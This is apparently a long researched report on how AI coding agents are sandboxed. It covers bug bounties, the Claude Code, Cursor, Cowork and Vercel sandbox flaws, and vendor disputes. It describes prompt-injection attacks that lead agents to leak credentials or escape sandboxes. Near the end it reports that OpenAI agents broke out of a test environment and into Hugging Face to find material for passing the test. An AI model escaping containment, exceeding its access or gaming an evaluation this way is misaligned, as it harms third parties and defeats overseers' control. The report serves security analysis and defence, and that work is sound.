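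Google announced kvmCTF in October 2023 with a top reward of $99,999, as SecurityWeek reported, and had raised it to $250,000 by the launch in June 2024. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) describes a test environment that entrants book in time slots, with a single host running a single virtual machine. An attack that only crashes the host earns $20,000.

Google's programme excludes flaws in QEMU, as Techzine notes, so VENOM would have earned nothing. Google can reasonably limit what it pays for, but it would be misleading to describe a product that runs QEMU on KVM as "covered by a $250,000 bounty", because the reward covers only KVM and an attacker could also target QEMU.

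Microsoft has paid up to $250,000 for Hyper-V flaws since 2017. Its programme also covers attacks from one virtual machine on another.

The size of a reward roughly indicates how much a vendor values a finding. Google offers nearly twice as much for an escape from KVM as for the best kernelCTF entry, which fits the common view that virtual machines are harder to escape than containers. The difference is weak evidence for that view, though, because Google may care more about KVM.

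A reward programme may also receive no reports for a while because it is closed, which has nothing to do with how secure the software is. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its separate programme for open-source software, after a sharp rise in automated submissions. Many of those were invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

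### NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System

A vendor can hire an outside firm to examine its product instead of inviting people to attack it through rewards and contests. AWS did this in late 2022 for its Nitro System, which combines custom hardware cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. Nitro has run every new virtual machine on AWS's main computing service since early 2018.

AWS commissioned the British security company NCC Group, which published its report in May 2023. The French edition is Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. The consultants examined seven claims:

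1. No AWS employee can log in to the host machines.
2. AWS's administrative commands cannot reach customers' content on a host.
3. Employees cannot read content in a host's own storage or on encrypted disks.
4. Employees cannot read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every such command.
7. The hosts run only tested and signed software, and no employee can put code on them directly.

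The consultants concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. The claims are about protecting customers from AWS's own staff, and none covers whether a hostile customer could break out of a virtual machine and reach the host or another customer, which is what someone running an untrusted agent would most want to know.

Redford and Kuan state that they excluded the Nitro hypervisor from their assessment, along with the hardware cards, the software on the cards and the physical security of the data centres.

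NCC Group's consultants also had limited access. They interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read documents that AWS provided. The internal documents stayed on an AWS system, and NCC Group made no copies. The consultants ran no practical tests and did not examine any component's implementation in depth. They write that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design.

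They also argue from motives, for example that access to customer data would run against AWS's business interests and that employees have no reason to have it. This may be true of nearly all employees, but it offers little reassurance about one who has been bribed or threatened.

AWS told customers that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". It also quoted the consultants' key finding, that they found no gaps, with the qualification "as a matter of design". The announcement is therefore accurate, but a customer could easily assume that an "independent architecture review of the Nitro System" covered the hypervisor.

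The review still has some value because it commits AWS to seven specific statements, most of which could each be refuted by a single counterexample. It also gives a second opinion on whether the design could work as AWS describes. But it is a poor substitute for a test, and it describes the design as AWS presented it in 2022 and 2023.

### From the maker's fix to the user's machine

Several groups have to act before a fix protects anyone. For a flaw in KVM, the kernel's developers change the main version of the code, then copy the change into the older versions they still support. Each Linux distributor tests the change and builds its own package, and companies that ship a complete system build a new release that includes it. Each operator then has to install the update and usually restart the host, which means moving or stopping every virtual machine on it.

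Januscape shows how long these steps can take. The Hacker News tracked the first fixes. Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) covered Ubuntu, and Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) covered Talos Linux, a distribution for running Kubernetes.

| Date in 2026 | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Developers add the fix to the main version of the kernel |
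| 4 July | Seven supported versions of the kernel include it |
| 5 July | Debian releases it for some of its versions |
| 6 July | Kim discloses the flaw; SUSE is still testing its updates, and Talos Linux has no fixed release |
| 11 July | All seven Ubuntu releases that Arnold lists are still waiting for the fix |

Ubuntu and Talos Linux later released fixes. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) says that users who had turned off nested virtualization could turn it back on after updating, and that not everyone had been able to turn it off.

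Linux had a fix on 19 June, but three weeks later none of the listed Ubuntu releases had it. The fix was public for 17 days before the announcement, which gave attackers the same kind of head start as Chrome's public fixes do.

Sometimes the slowest step in fixing a flaw is the operator installing the update. The kernel's developers fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-23111, on 5 February 2026. On 8 June, the company Exodus Intelligence published a detailed exploit for it that could break out of a container, according to The Hacker News. Operators had four months to update before attackers could use those instructions against them.

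Makers of agent sandboxes choose which version of the isolation software to ship, so a fix to that software reaches their users only after they adopt it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured this delay for five products. For flaws disclosed in a coordinated way, the makers of the isolation software typically had a fix on the day of disclosure. The products' delays ranged from zero to more than 471 days.

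gVisor had no such delay, because users get it directly from its makers. Arrakis, an open-source sandbox, had last updated its hypervisor in February 2025, more than 15 months before the study. In the version of E2B that customers run themselves, the default copy of Firecracker had not changed for 399 days, although E2B had published newer builds that the default did not use. An old version isn't necessarily vulnerable, but a customer cannot assume that it includes a fix released in the meantime.

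The same product can be safe or unsafe depending on how someone installs it. Daytona, another of the five, uses runc, and its standard instructions install a version from Docker that includes the November 2025 fixes. An operator who installs Ubuntu's runc package instead may never get those fixes, because Ubuntu declined to add them to its older version, calling the change too intrusive.

A claim of isolation therefore needs to include software versions, but for Linux the kernel's version number may not be enough. Distributors often backport fixes, meaning they copy them into older versions, so a kernel with an old number can be safe. The Hacker News and UW–Madison advise administrators to check their distributor's records. To make a useful claim, an operator would name the isolation software, the distributor's kernel package, the date it installed them, and any setting that matters, such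 as nested virtualization.

Customers of a hosted service usually cannot check any of this. For example, Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not establish which Firecracker version E2B uses in its own cloud. An operator can fill part of the gap by publishing patching timelines, as AWS (2026) did in a May 2026 bulletin for services affected by a group of Linux kernel flaws.

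## Claude Code: when the documentation and the sandbox disagreed

On 20 October 2025 Anthropic introduced an optional sandbox for Claude Code. Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce its process restrictions. Anthropic wrote the rest, including the filter that limits which internet destinations the agent's commands can reach, and published the code, so outsiders could compare Anthropic's descriptions of the sandbox with how the sandbox worked.

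### What Anthropic promised

In its launch post, Anthropic said the sandbox's file isolation would stop an agent that was following an attacker's instructions from changing sensitive system files. Network isolation would stop it from leaking private information or downloading malware. With both in place, Anthropic wrote, even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated", and a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys, the files used to log in to other machines. Anthropic called the software a research preview but did not qualify this promise.

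The sandbox also made Claude Code less tiresome to use. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's review of its own security work, reports that users had approved about 93% of permission requests and that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that file isolation let Claude access or modify only specific directories. But its documentation from the same autumn described a default that let commands read nearly the whole computer. A year later, the company added that this default includes files containing credentials. Since commands could read SSH keys, the promise about those keys depended mainly on the network filter to stop commands from sending them elsewhere.

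An internal exercise in February 2026 showed how important that filter could be. One of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 repeat runs Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instructions appeared to come from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could reliably stop such an attack.

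### What runs inside the sandbox

In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic says the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, and lists what runs outside it. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, have the user's full access to the computer. Local MCP servers, helper programs that give Claude extra tools, have the same access.

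A user could easily misjudge these limits, because blocking a folder in the sandbox settings does not stop Claude's built-in file reader from reading it, and an allowlist for shell commands does not restrict the built-in web tool. For a single boundary around everything, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandbox software.

The sandbox is off by default and does not work on Windows unless the user runs Claude Code inside Windows's Linux environment. Even when the sandbox is on, Claude may request permission to rerun a failed command outside it. The user's settings determine who approves the request, and in the most permissive mode the request needs no approval. Users can forbid these retries.

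Anthropic acknowledges the weakness of this design in its review. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions, and a hostile prompt or a tired user's approval can cause it to skip them. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had no such process.

### CVE-2025-66479: an empty list that allowed everything

The library behind the sandbox, sandbox-runtime, takes a list of the internet domains that commands may contact. Anthropic documented an empty list as meaning no network access, but an empty list actually switched the network restrictions off. The sandbox limited commands to the listed domains only if the list contained at least one.

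The fault was in Anthropic's code, and only Anthropic could correct it for everyone. It differed from a typical misconfiguration because the users had chosen the correct setting, and from a typical escape because nobody had to break through anything.

A user could have discovered the problem by trying a single connection. Anthropic's documentation recommended testing the sandbox's configuration, but only to check that it didn't block legitimate work.

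GitHub user bendrucker raised the problem on 18 November 2025. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, says he found it independently and reported it three days later. Anthropic released a fixed version of Claude Code on 26 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. That was five days after Guan's report, the same time Google took to fix CVE-2025-2783 in Chrome.

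Guan objected to how Anthropic told users about the vulnerability. Anthropic assigned a CVE to the library, whose name most Claude Code users would not recognise, and none to Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan asked for a second CVE and that Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library". Guan also objected that Anthropic never warned Claude Code's users that their network restrictions might have been off for more than a month.

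The official record supports most of this. The advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), names only sandbox-runtime, not Claude Code, and thanks bendrucker, not Guan. Anthropic did publish an advisory for the library, so the complaint that there was none holds only for Claude Code. The advisory appeared on 4 December, eight days after the release of the corrected Claude Code. Guan gave the date as 2 December, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists as the day the CVE number was reserved.

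The record rates the flaw at 1.8 out of 10, based on an assumed low loss of confidentiality and no effect on other systems. That rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that, without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys. The score may make more sense for the library alone than for an agent that can read a developer's whole computer.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for assigning the CVE to the library. Other programs can use the same code, and a flaw in runc also gets one CVE no matter how many products contain it. But when runc's maintainers announced the 2019 flaw, AWS and Google published guidance for their own customers. Anthropic makes both the library and Claude Code, so no other company was responsible for warning Claude Code's users.

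The 2025 release notes may not have mentioned the network fix at all. Guan took a line about "proxy DNS resolution" in the notes for version 2.0.55 to be a vague description of the fix. But Salis, who summarised that release, describes the line as a change to a separate option for looking up internet names. Anthropic still listed that option in its release notes in November 2026.

### Two later flaws and two ways of announcing them

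In 2026, Guan found another flaw in the network filter. It could let sandboxed code contact servers that the user's allowlist should have blocked. He said the flaw had existed since the sandbox launched and affected people whose allowlists contained wildcards, entries that cover many addresses under one domain.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found and fixed the problem. The fix appeared in the library's public code on 27 March and reached users on 31 March, in version 2.1.88. Guan filed his report on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version, but he told Lyons that he did not dispute Anthropic's timeline. He objected that there was still no CVE, advisory or release note when he published his findings on 20 May. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that anyone could view the change in the public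 code.

That reply is true but doesn't help most users, because few people who run a coding agent read changes to its libraries. Attackers have a good reason to read them. The following day ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, issued its own notice, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026).

Anthropic announced CVE-2026-39861 more openly. In Claude Code before version 2.1.64, a sandboxed command and the unsandboxed part of the program could together write files outside the project folder without asking the user. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* credits a researcher known as philts, who reported the flaw through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports.

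This time the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), names Claude Code itself. It appeared on 21 April and listed the version users needed. A CISA assessment added to the record that day listed no known exploitation. The record rates the flaw 7.7 (high). GitHub's advisory on the flaw, *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), also lists a score of 10.0, the maximum, under an older version of the same scoring system.

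The website *Claude Code Changelog* dates version 2.1.69, which came after the fix, to 5 March, so users had been able to install the fix for at least 47 days before the advisory. Delaying an advisory can be sensible, as when Google withholds the details of Chrome flaws until most users have updated. Anthropic said that users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

| | Empty allowlist | Second network flaw | Writing outside the project |
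|---|---|---|---|
| Credited finder | bendrucker | Anthropic's own team | philts |
| Fixed in Claude Code | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 | By 5 March 2026 |
| Advisory | 4 December 2025, for the library | None by 20 May 2026 | 21 April 2026, for Claude Code |
| Severity score | 1.8 | None | 7.7 |

Anthropic may publish an advisory when an outsider is the first to report a flaw, and attach it to whichever component contained the mistake. That would fit all three cases, but three are too few to show that this is its policy. Such a policy would also mean that users never hear about the flaws Anthropic finds first.

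Automatic updates weaken the case for an advisory because they protect most users without requiring them to read anything, but they don't help with data that may already have left the machine. Guan advised people with affected settings to treat the five and a half months before the second fix as a possible leak. Users need to know the flaw existed before they can act on that advice, for example by replacing their passwords and keys. Guan told Lyons that he can accept a vendor's decision not to issue a CVE, but that "the advisory is a must".

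Guan also argued that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because its users believe they are protected. This is too strong as a general rule, since the limits on writing files did not depend on the network filter, and the people who approved 93% of requests were not supervising closely before the sandbox. Still, an unnoticed hole matters more once the sandbox has replaced requests for approval.

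Later press and official summaries made the record less clear. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the network flaws as critical and patched without public disclosure or advisories. The entry overlooks the library's advisory and its rating of 1.8. Lyons says Guan reported the first flaw, while SecurityWeek credits a different researcher.

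Release notes are an unreliable substitute for advisories. Anthropic's *Changelog* for 17 April 2026 labels three entries "Security". A fourth change stopped some commands from running outside the sandbox without the user's permission. It appears without that label, among fixes for table formatting and a misleading status message, so anyone who searched the notes for "Security" would have missed it.

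### How the documentation changed

Anthropic substantially rewrote its description of the sandbox between autumn 2025 and October 2026. The first version had a section on security limitations, which covered the risks of allowing access to broad domains and of settings that weakened the sandbox. But it also said that after a successful prompt injection "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure", and that an attacker's code could not send data to the attacker's servers.

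| Subject | Autumn 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General promise | The system "remains secure" after prompt injection | Unchanged | Removed; the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" |
| Built-in file tools | No mention that they run outside | Listed as outside, near the end | Listed as outside, in the first paragraph |
| Hooks and local MCP servers | No mention that they run outside | No mention that they run outside | Listed as outside, in the first paragraph |
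| Retrying a command outside the sandbox | No mention | Described | Described for each permission mode |
| What happens if the sandbox cannot start | No mention | Commands run without it | Commands run without it |
| Advice on testing | Check that legitimate work still runs | Unchanged | Check that the sandbox blocks what it should |

The May 2026 version is the oddest of the three, because Anthropic had added several exceptions but kept the original promise and the statement that data could not reach an attacker's servers. By then it had fixed two flaws that made this statement false for some users. On a separate security page in June, Anthropic described write access as "strictly confined to the project scope" and called this a "clear security boundary". That had not been true of versions of Claude Code before 2.1.64, though Anthropic had at least treated the failure as a vulnerability.

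The October 2026 text is much easier to check because Anthropic includes a few commands that users can try through Claude to see whether the sandbox blocks them. Anthropic also warns that a command typed directly into Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it. A similar test of network access in October 2025 would have exposed the empty-list problem on the first day.

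Anthropic also now records some earlier behaviour by version number. For example, it notes that before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox. Users can work out from this whether an old installation was exposed, which they could not do from the 2025 release notes.

The newer page is more precise than the first, but several times as long. Whether a particular command runs inside the sandbox can depend on the permission mode, several settings files and the version. An expert can test more of the page's individual statements, but an ordinary user may find it harder to know what their own setup does. The page cites no outside test of the sandbox.

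Some defaults have changed less than the documentation. Commands can still read credential files unless the user blocks access, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect. These defaults fit poorly with Anthropic's conclusion from the February exercise that an agent's environment should keep such files out of reach. Anthropic has added optional controls, including one in late October 2026 that stops the built-in file tools from writing outside the working folders.

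### What outsiders could verify in the open code

Anthropic says it published the sandbox's code "so the boundary is auditable". This worked in the first case, where Guan found the empty-list flaw by reading the library's code and then confirmed it in Claude Code. The public history of changes also helped settle the dispute over the second flaw, because anyone could see that Anthropic's fix came a week before Guan's report.

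But public code only helps if someone examines it well. By Guan's dating, the second flaw was in the open library for more than five months. The VENOM and Januscape flaws were likewise in public code for years.

Both network flaws were in Anthropic's custom code, not in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. In its review, Anthropic likewise calls the layer a company builds itself the weakest, citing a failure in Claude Cowork. The risks it says it missed in Claude Code are the phishing exercise and some flaws that took effect before a user had agreed to trust a project. It does not list Guan's two findings.

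An audit of the library also covers only part of the boundary. The library restricts the commands that Claude Code passes to it, but Claude Code chooses which commands to pass and carries out some file operations itself. CVE-2026-39861 arose from the interaction between the two, so a reviewer who read only the library's code could have missed it.

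## Coding agents and hosted sandboxes: disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Anthropic and Guan argued about how to announce the flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but both treated them as flaws. In other 2026 disclosures, the vendor and the finder disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. Vendors usually decide this based on their threat model. They can reject a report that assumes a kind of attacker the threat model leaves out, even if the demonstration works.

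Google publishes in advance how Chrome's severity ratings depend on what an attacker already controls. For Cursor and Claude Cowork, the vendor's reasoning became public mainly because someone who had reported an issue described the vendor's rejection of the report.

### Cursor: rejected in February, rated critical in June

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Since version 2, it has by default run the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox without asking the user first. According to Ravia's *DuneSlide* (2026), the sandbox was meant to spare users constant approval requests while keeping a successful prompt injection from taking over the computer.

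Itay Ravia leads AI research at Cato Networks, a network security company. His team found two flaws that let an agent following hostile instructions write files outside the project and then run commands without the sandbox. Cato reported both to Cursor on 19 February 2026.

Cursor rejected the reports four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor said its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official connection to Linear, a project-management service.

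This position has some merit, because users choose which servers to connect and the maker of an editor cannot vet everything that outside services send back. Promising safety regardless of what a connected server does would be a large commitment for a vendor.

But in Cato's scenario, a legitimate MCP server could pass on instructions that an attacker had written. Ravia adds that the same instructions could arrive in a web search result, with no MCP server involved. Limiting the damage from a misled agent is also one of the main reasons to have a sandbox, and a sandbox whose threat model leaves out misled agents protects against little more than accidents.

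The rejection also fitted badly with Cursor's handling of an earlier sandbox escape, which it had fixed in version 2.5. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268*, a Croatian copy of a public vulnerability record, describes that escape as the work of a "malicious agent (ie prompt injection)". Akaoma's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) dates the record to 13 February, ten days before the rejection. The rejection may therefore have been one reviewer's reading of the threat model, not a settled policy.

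Cato took both reports directly to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April, 42 days after the first report. It confirmed the second fix to Cato only on 1 June, and the flaws received CVE numbers on 5 June.

The public entries followed on 25 June, 84 days after the fix. Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) lists them as *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) and *CVE-2026-50549* (2026). Each rates its flaw critical and describes the attacker as a "malicious agent". The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) scores each flaw 9.8 out of 10, or 9.3 under the newer version of the scale.

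Cato is the only source for the reason behind the February rejection, but the official entries confirm the flaws, their severity and the version that fixed them. Within about four months, the same flaws in the two reports went from being considered outside the threat model to receiving nearly the highest possible severity score.

### Pillar's seven findings

On 20 July the security company Pillar began publishing a series of findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel explain in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that in almost every case the agent wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later trusted, rather than breaking the sandbox directly.

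| Product | Findings | Vendor's response, as Pillar listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | Fixed all three; one still had no CVE number |
| Codex | 1 | Fixed; OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Antigravity | 2 | Google accepted both as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit; no fix listed |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | 1, shared | Fixed, with a single advisory |

No vendor in the table rejected a finding outright. The disagreement was over how much the findings mattered.

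Press accounts described these responses imprecisely. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had patched and that Google had downgraded its two findings. But only three companies make the four products, and Google is one of them. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (2026) contrasts with Google's judgment that its two cases were difficult to exploit. Pillar's overview gives no success rates that would help a reader decide between the two descriptions.

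Google reasoned that an attacker would have to deceive the user, or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Raters normally consider this when they assign severity. Project files could start programs on a developer's computer long before AI agents existed, so anyone who marks a stranger's project as trusted accepts some risk.

On the other hand, developers often open strangers' projects, and a sandbox is supposed to make that safer. One of the Antigravity findings was a way around a setting called Secure Mode, which users would probably turn on for the projects they trusted least. The difficulty of an attack is a good reason to give it a lower rating, but the setting's name is still inaccurate.

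The same behaviour can be a vulnerability in one product and a documented limit in another. Docker, for example, makes users responsible for checking an agent's edits in a shared project folder. Under those terms, much of what Pillar reported would be a scope gap rather than a vulnerability. Cursor treated similar findings as flaws and fixed them. A buyer who compared the two products by counting CVEs would therefore penalise Cursor for agreeing to defend against more.

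Cohen and colleagues advise buyers to ask what an agent can write and which programs outside the sandbox trust those files. This is good advice for any coding agent. But they go too far when they conclude that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". Coding agents exist to write programs that someone will later run, so by that standard hardly any could be sandboxed.

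### Claude Cowork on Windows: an attacker already on the computer

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Claude Cowork than for Claude Code because office workers are less likely to judge correctly whether a shell command is safe. InfoQ (2026) says the agent originally ran in a full virtual machine that could access only the folder the user selected, and the user's credentials stayed outside. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program onto the user's computer to make Cowork more reliable, but kept running the agent's code in the virtual machine. In its May 2026 review, Anthropic described the goal of its containment work as "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach".

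On 20 March 2026 the security company Armadin reported a chain of flaws in the Windows version of Claude Cowork. An attacker could use the flaws to run commands with full administrative rights inside Cowork's virtual machine and remove the limits on the machine's network access. Anthropic replied on 24 March that this did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. Armadin published its findings on 1 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reported both positions.

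In the attack which that headline calls a "full sandbox escape", Armadin's attacker started on the user's computer and went into the virtual machine. The attacker then got past an inner layer of restrictions but stayed inside the virtual machine. Many readers would misread the phrase to mean that an agent broke out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer.

This gives Anthropic a solid argument, because someone who can already run programs under a user's account can usually read that user's files and send them elsewhere without using Cowork. The virtual machine is meant to protect the computer from the agent, and Armadin did not show that this protection fails.

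Armadin can reply that Anthropic had put a check at this point. Cowork is supposed to accept commands only from Anthropic's own software and to keep sessions apart, which would make little sense if there were no intruders to keep out. An intruder can also hide inside the virtual machine, because a company's security software often has trouble monitoring activity there. Armadin notes that such machines used to be mainly for developers, and that Cowork puts them on the computers of people with no technical background. It advises organisations that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, the program that includes it.

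Docker makes a broader argument that also counts against Anthropic's reasoning. It says coding agents have weakened the old defence that an attacker must already be on the machine. An agent may follow instructions it finds in a file, carry out several steps in a row and act with the user's own permissions, so an attacker can now use hostile text to do some of what used to require access to the machine. Docker sells sandboxes, but the argument is sound. To apply it here, someone would have to show that an agent could be misled into taking Armadin's first step on the host. In the attack that SiliconANGLE describes, the researchers took that step themselves.

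On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that Armadin had not shown an agent escaping to the user's computer. Anthropic was less convincing in treating the whole report as a non-security issue, because the attack also switched off Cowork's network limits.

### Claude Cowork on the Mac: an attacker inside the sandbox

Anthropic could not use the same objection against a separate finding that the security firm Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July, because this attack started with the agent inside the virtual machine. The researchers gave Cowork access to one shared folder on a Mac, and the agent could read and change files outside it, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. The exposed files included SSH keys and cloud credentials.

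The reported escape relied on both a flaw in Linux and how the operator chose to set up the virtual machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the machine had a writable connection to the Mac's entire file system. This is hard to reconcile with the design InfoQ describes, in which the machine could access only the selected folder. The agent did not need to break out of the hypervisor, because the operator had already shared far more than the user had chosen.

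Anthropic responded by running Cowork in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls this a partial mitigation. People who still run Cowork locally have to tighten their own settings.

Changing the default keeps an agent's code off the user's Mac, and Anthropic could do it without waiting for every Mac user to install a patched copy of Linux. Anthropic also didn't cause the flaw in Linux. But it had justified the virtual machine by pointing out that Cowork's users were poorly placed to judge shell commands. Those users are even less likely to know how to harden a virtual machine.

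Accomplish AI, which found the issue, estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. This figure is an estimate of how many people ran Cowork locally, not how many were attacked. The Next Web describes them as exposed before the issue "was addressed", but it was not addressed for anyone who continued to run Cowork locally.

### Vercel Sandbox: a leak through an approved server

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also rents out sandboxes for untrusted code. It runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM and filters its network traffic outside the microVM, where code in the sandbox cannot change the filter.

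Vercel made strong promises about this filter. It wrote in *Sandbox firewall*, a documentation page from February 2026, that untrusted code could handle users' data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated". In the filter's announcement, Vercel gave an example with an allowlist of its own services and noted that the code could reach those and "nothing else".

In August Vercel went further with a post on its blog, Tuttle's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026), which argues that untrusted code can escape containment without leaving its virtual machine if it finds one network path the designers missed. Tuttle counts "every intentionally permitted destination" as part of the practical security boundary. Vercel had thus publicly committed itself to a very wide boundary, though vendors in a dispute often argue for a narrower one.

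A week later Vercel invited people to test it, offering up to $50,000 per report from a pool of $1 million between 18 August and 1 September. The rules assumed that hostile code had full control inside the microVM. Reaching another customer's sandbox, contacting a destination the customer had not authorised and getting data out all counted as failures. Vercel (2026) excluded escapes from the container inside the microVM, explaining that the container was there for developers' convenience. Testers could therefore see what Vercel would accept before they started.

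On 12 October the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter. Smalley reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) that data could leave the sandbox through a server on the customer's allowlist, and that server would then contact an attacker's server. The sandbox itself never contacted an unapproved address.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, is the only source for Vercel's answer. He told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman said AIR had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw, but could not rule it out.

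Vercel could reasonably argue that its filter had worked. The sandbox contacted a server that the customer had approved, and no sandbox vendor controls what other people's servers do next. Anthropic similarly warns its own users about allowing broad domains. Many vendors would have called AIR's finding a scope gap and added a paragraph to the documentation.

Vercel's own statements make that difficult, because it had included permitted destinations in the boundary and listed data theft among the failures it would pay for. The promise of no risk was also wrong for any customer whose allowlist included a server that could be used in this way. If Hoffman's account is accurate, Vercel didn't dispute that the finding was a vulnerability. AIR's report would not have contradicted a narrower claim that the sandbox makes direct connections only to listed destinations.

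#### Which side the attacker starts on

Three days after AIR's publication, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) covered a finding from Vercel's challenge that was much harder to dispute. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai had found a Linux kernel flaw that let code in a sandbox read parts of the host's memory. He demonstrated this on Vercel's live service, and Vercel confirmed it.

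Yibelo also took full control of a host, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to resemble Vercel's. He said he was not claiming to have done this in any vendor's live service. Vercel said that no entrant in the challenge demonstrated access to customers' own data. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

According to the public record of this flaw, an attacker must already be running code inside a virtual machine. That requirement did not disqualify Yibelo's report, although it resembles Anthropic's objection to Armadin. Vercel sells a place to run hostile code, so it normally expects hostile code inside the sandbox. Armadin's attacker, by contrast, started on the computer that the virtual machine was meant to protect. Knowing that an attack "requires prior access" therefore helps little in judging its importance unless we also know which side of the boundary the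 attacker needs access to.

### What finders and vendors have to gain

Most of those who reported these flaws sell security products or services. Armadin, led by the founder of the security company Mandiant, is developing a system that simulates attacks. It raised $189.9 million in March, the same month it reported the Cowork flaws to Anthropic. Pillar uses its post to promote a product that tracks which files an agent wrote and which programs later used them. Ravia ends by telling readers to "Stay Tuned" and announcing that Cato is reporting vulnerabilities in all the popular coding agents.

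These interests influence how the findings are described, but they don't make the findings false. A finder benefits when a narrow flaw gets a memorable name, when "escape" means crossing any layer, and when the estimate of affected users is large. Hoffman also benefits if the flaw he found is hard to fix.

Official advisories and vendors' own statements are better evidence, but they support some findings better than others. Cursor's fixes and the public entries support Cato's claims of two flaws. Vercel confirmed Yibelo's memory leak, but not a takeover of a live host. For Armadin's chain, the only such evidence is Anthropic's reported response, in which it disputed the chain's importance. SiliconANGLE does not report that Anthropic denied the attack worked.

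Vendors also have reasons to describe a dispute in their own favor. A vendor that rejects a report may avoid a bounty payment, an embarrassing CVE and the work of a fix. Vercel's million-dollar challenge was an advertisement as well as a test. A vendor's first answer can also be wrong, as Cursor's was in February. Cato had the staff and a commercial reason to keep pressing, but a volunteer who found the same two flaws might have given up, and Cursor's users might then have waited much longer for the fix.

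## OpenAI's "highly isolated" test environment and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Agents running on two of those models used a previously unknown flaw in a shared service, which supplied their sandboxes with software packages, to leave the company's research environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI found out a week after Hugging Face had stopped them.

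The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a vulnerability in a program. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure the models' maximum capability. It therefore relied solely on the sandbox and its network controls to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

### Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July

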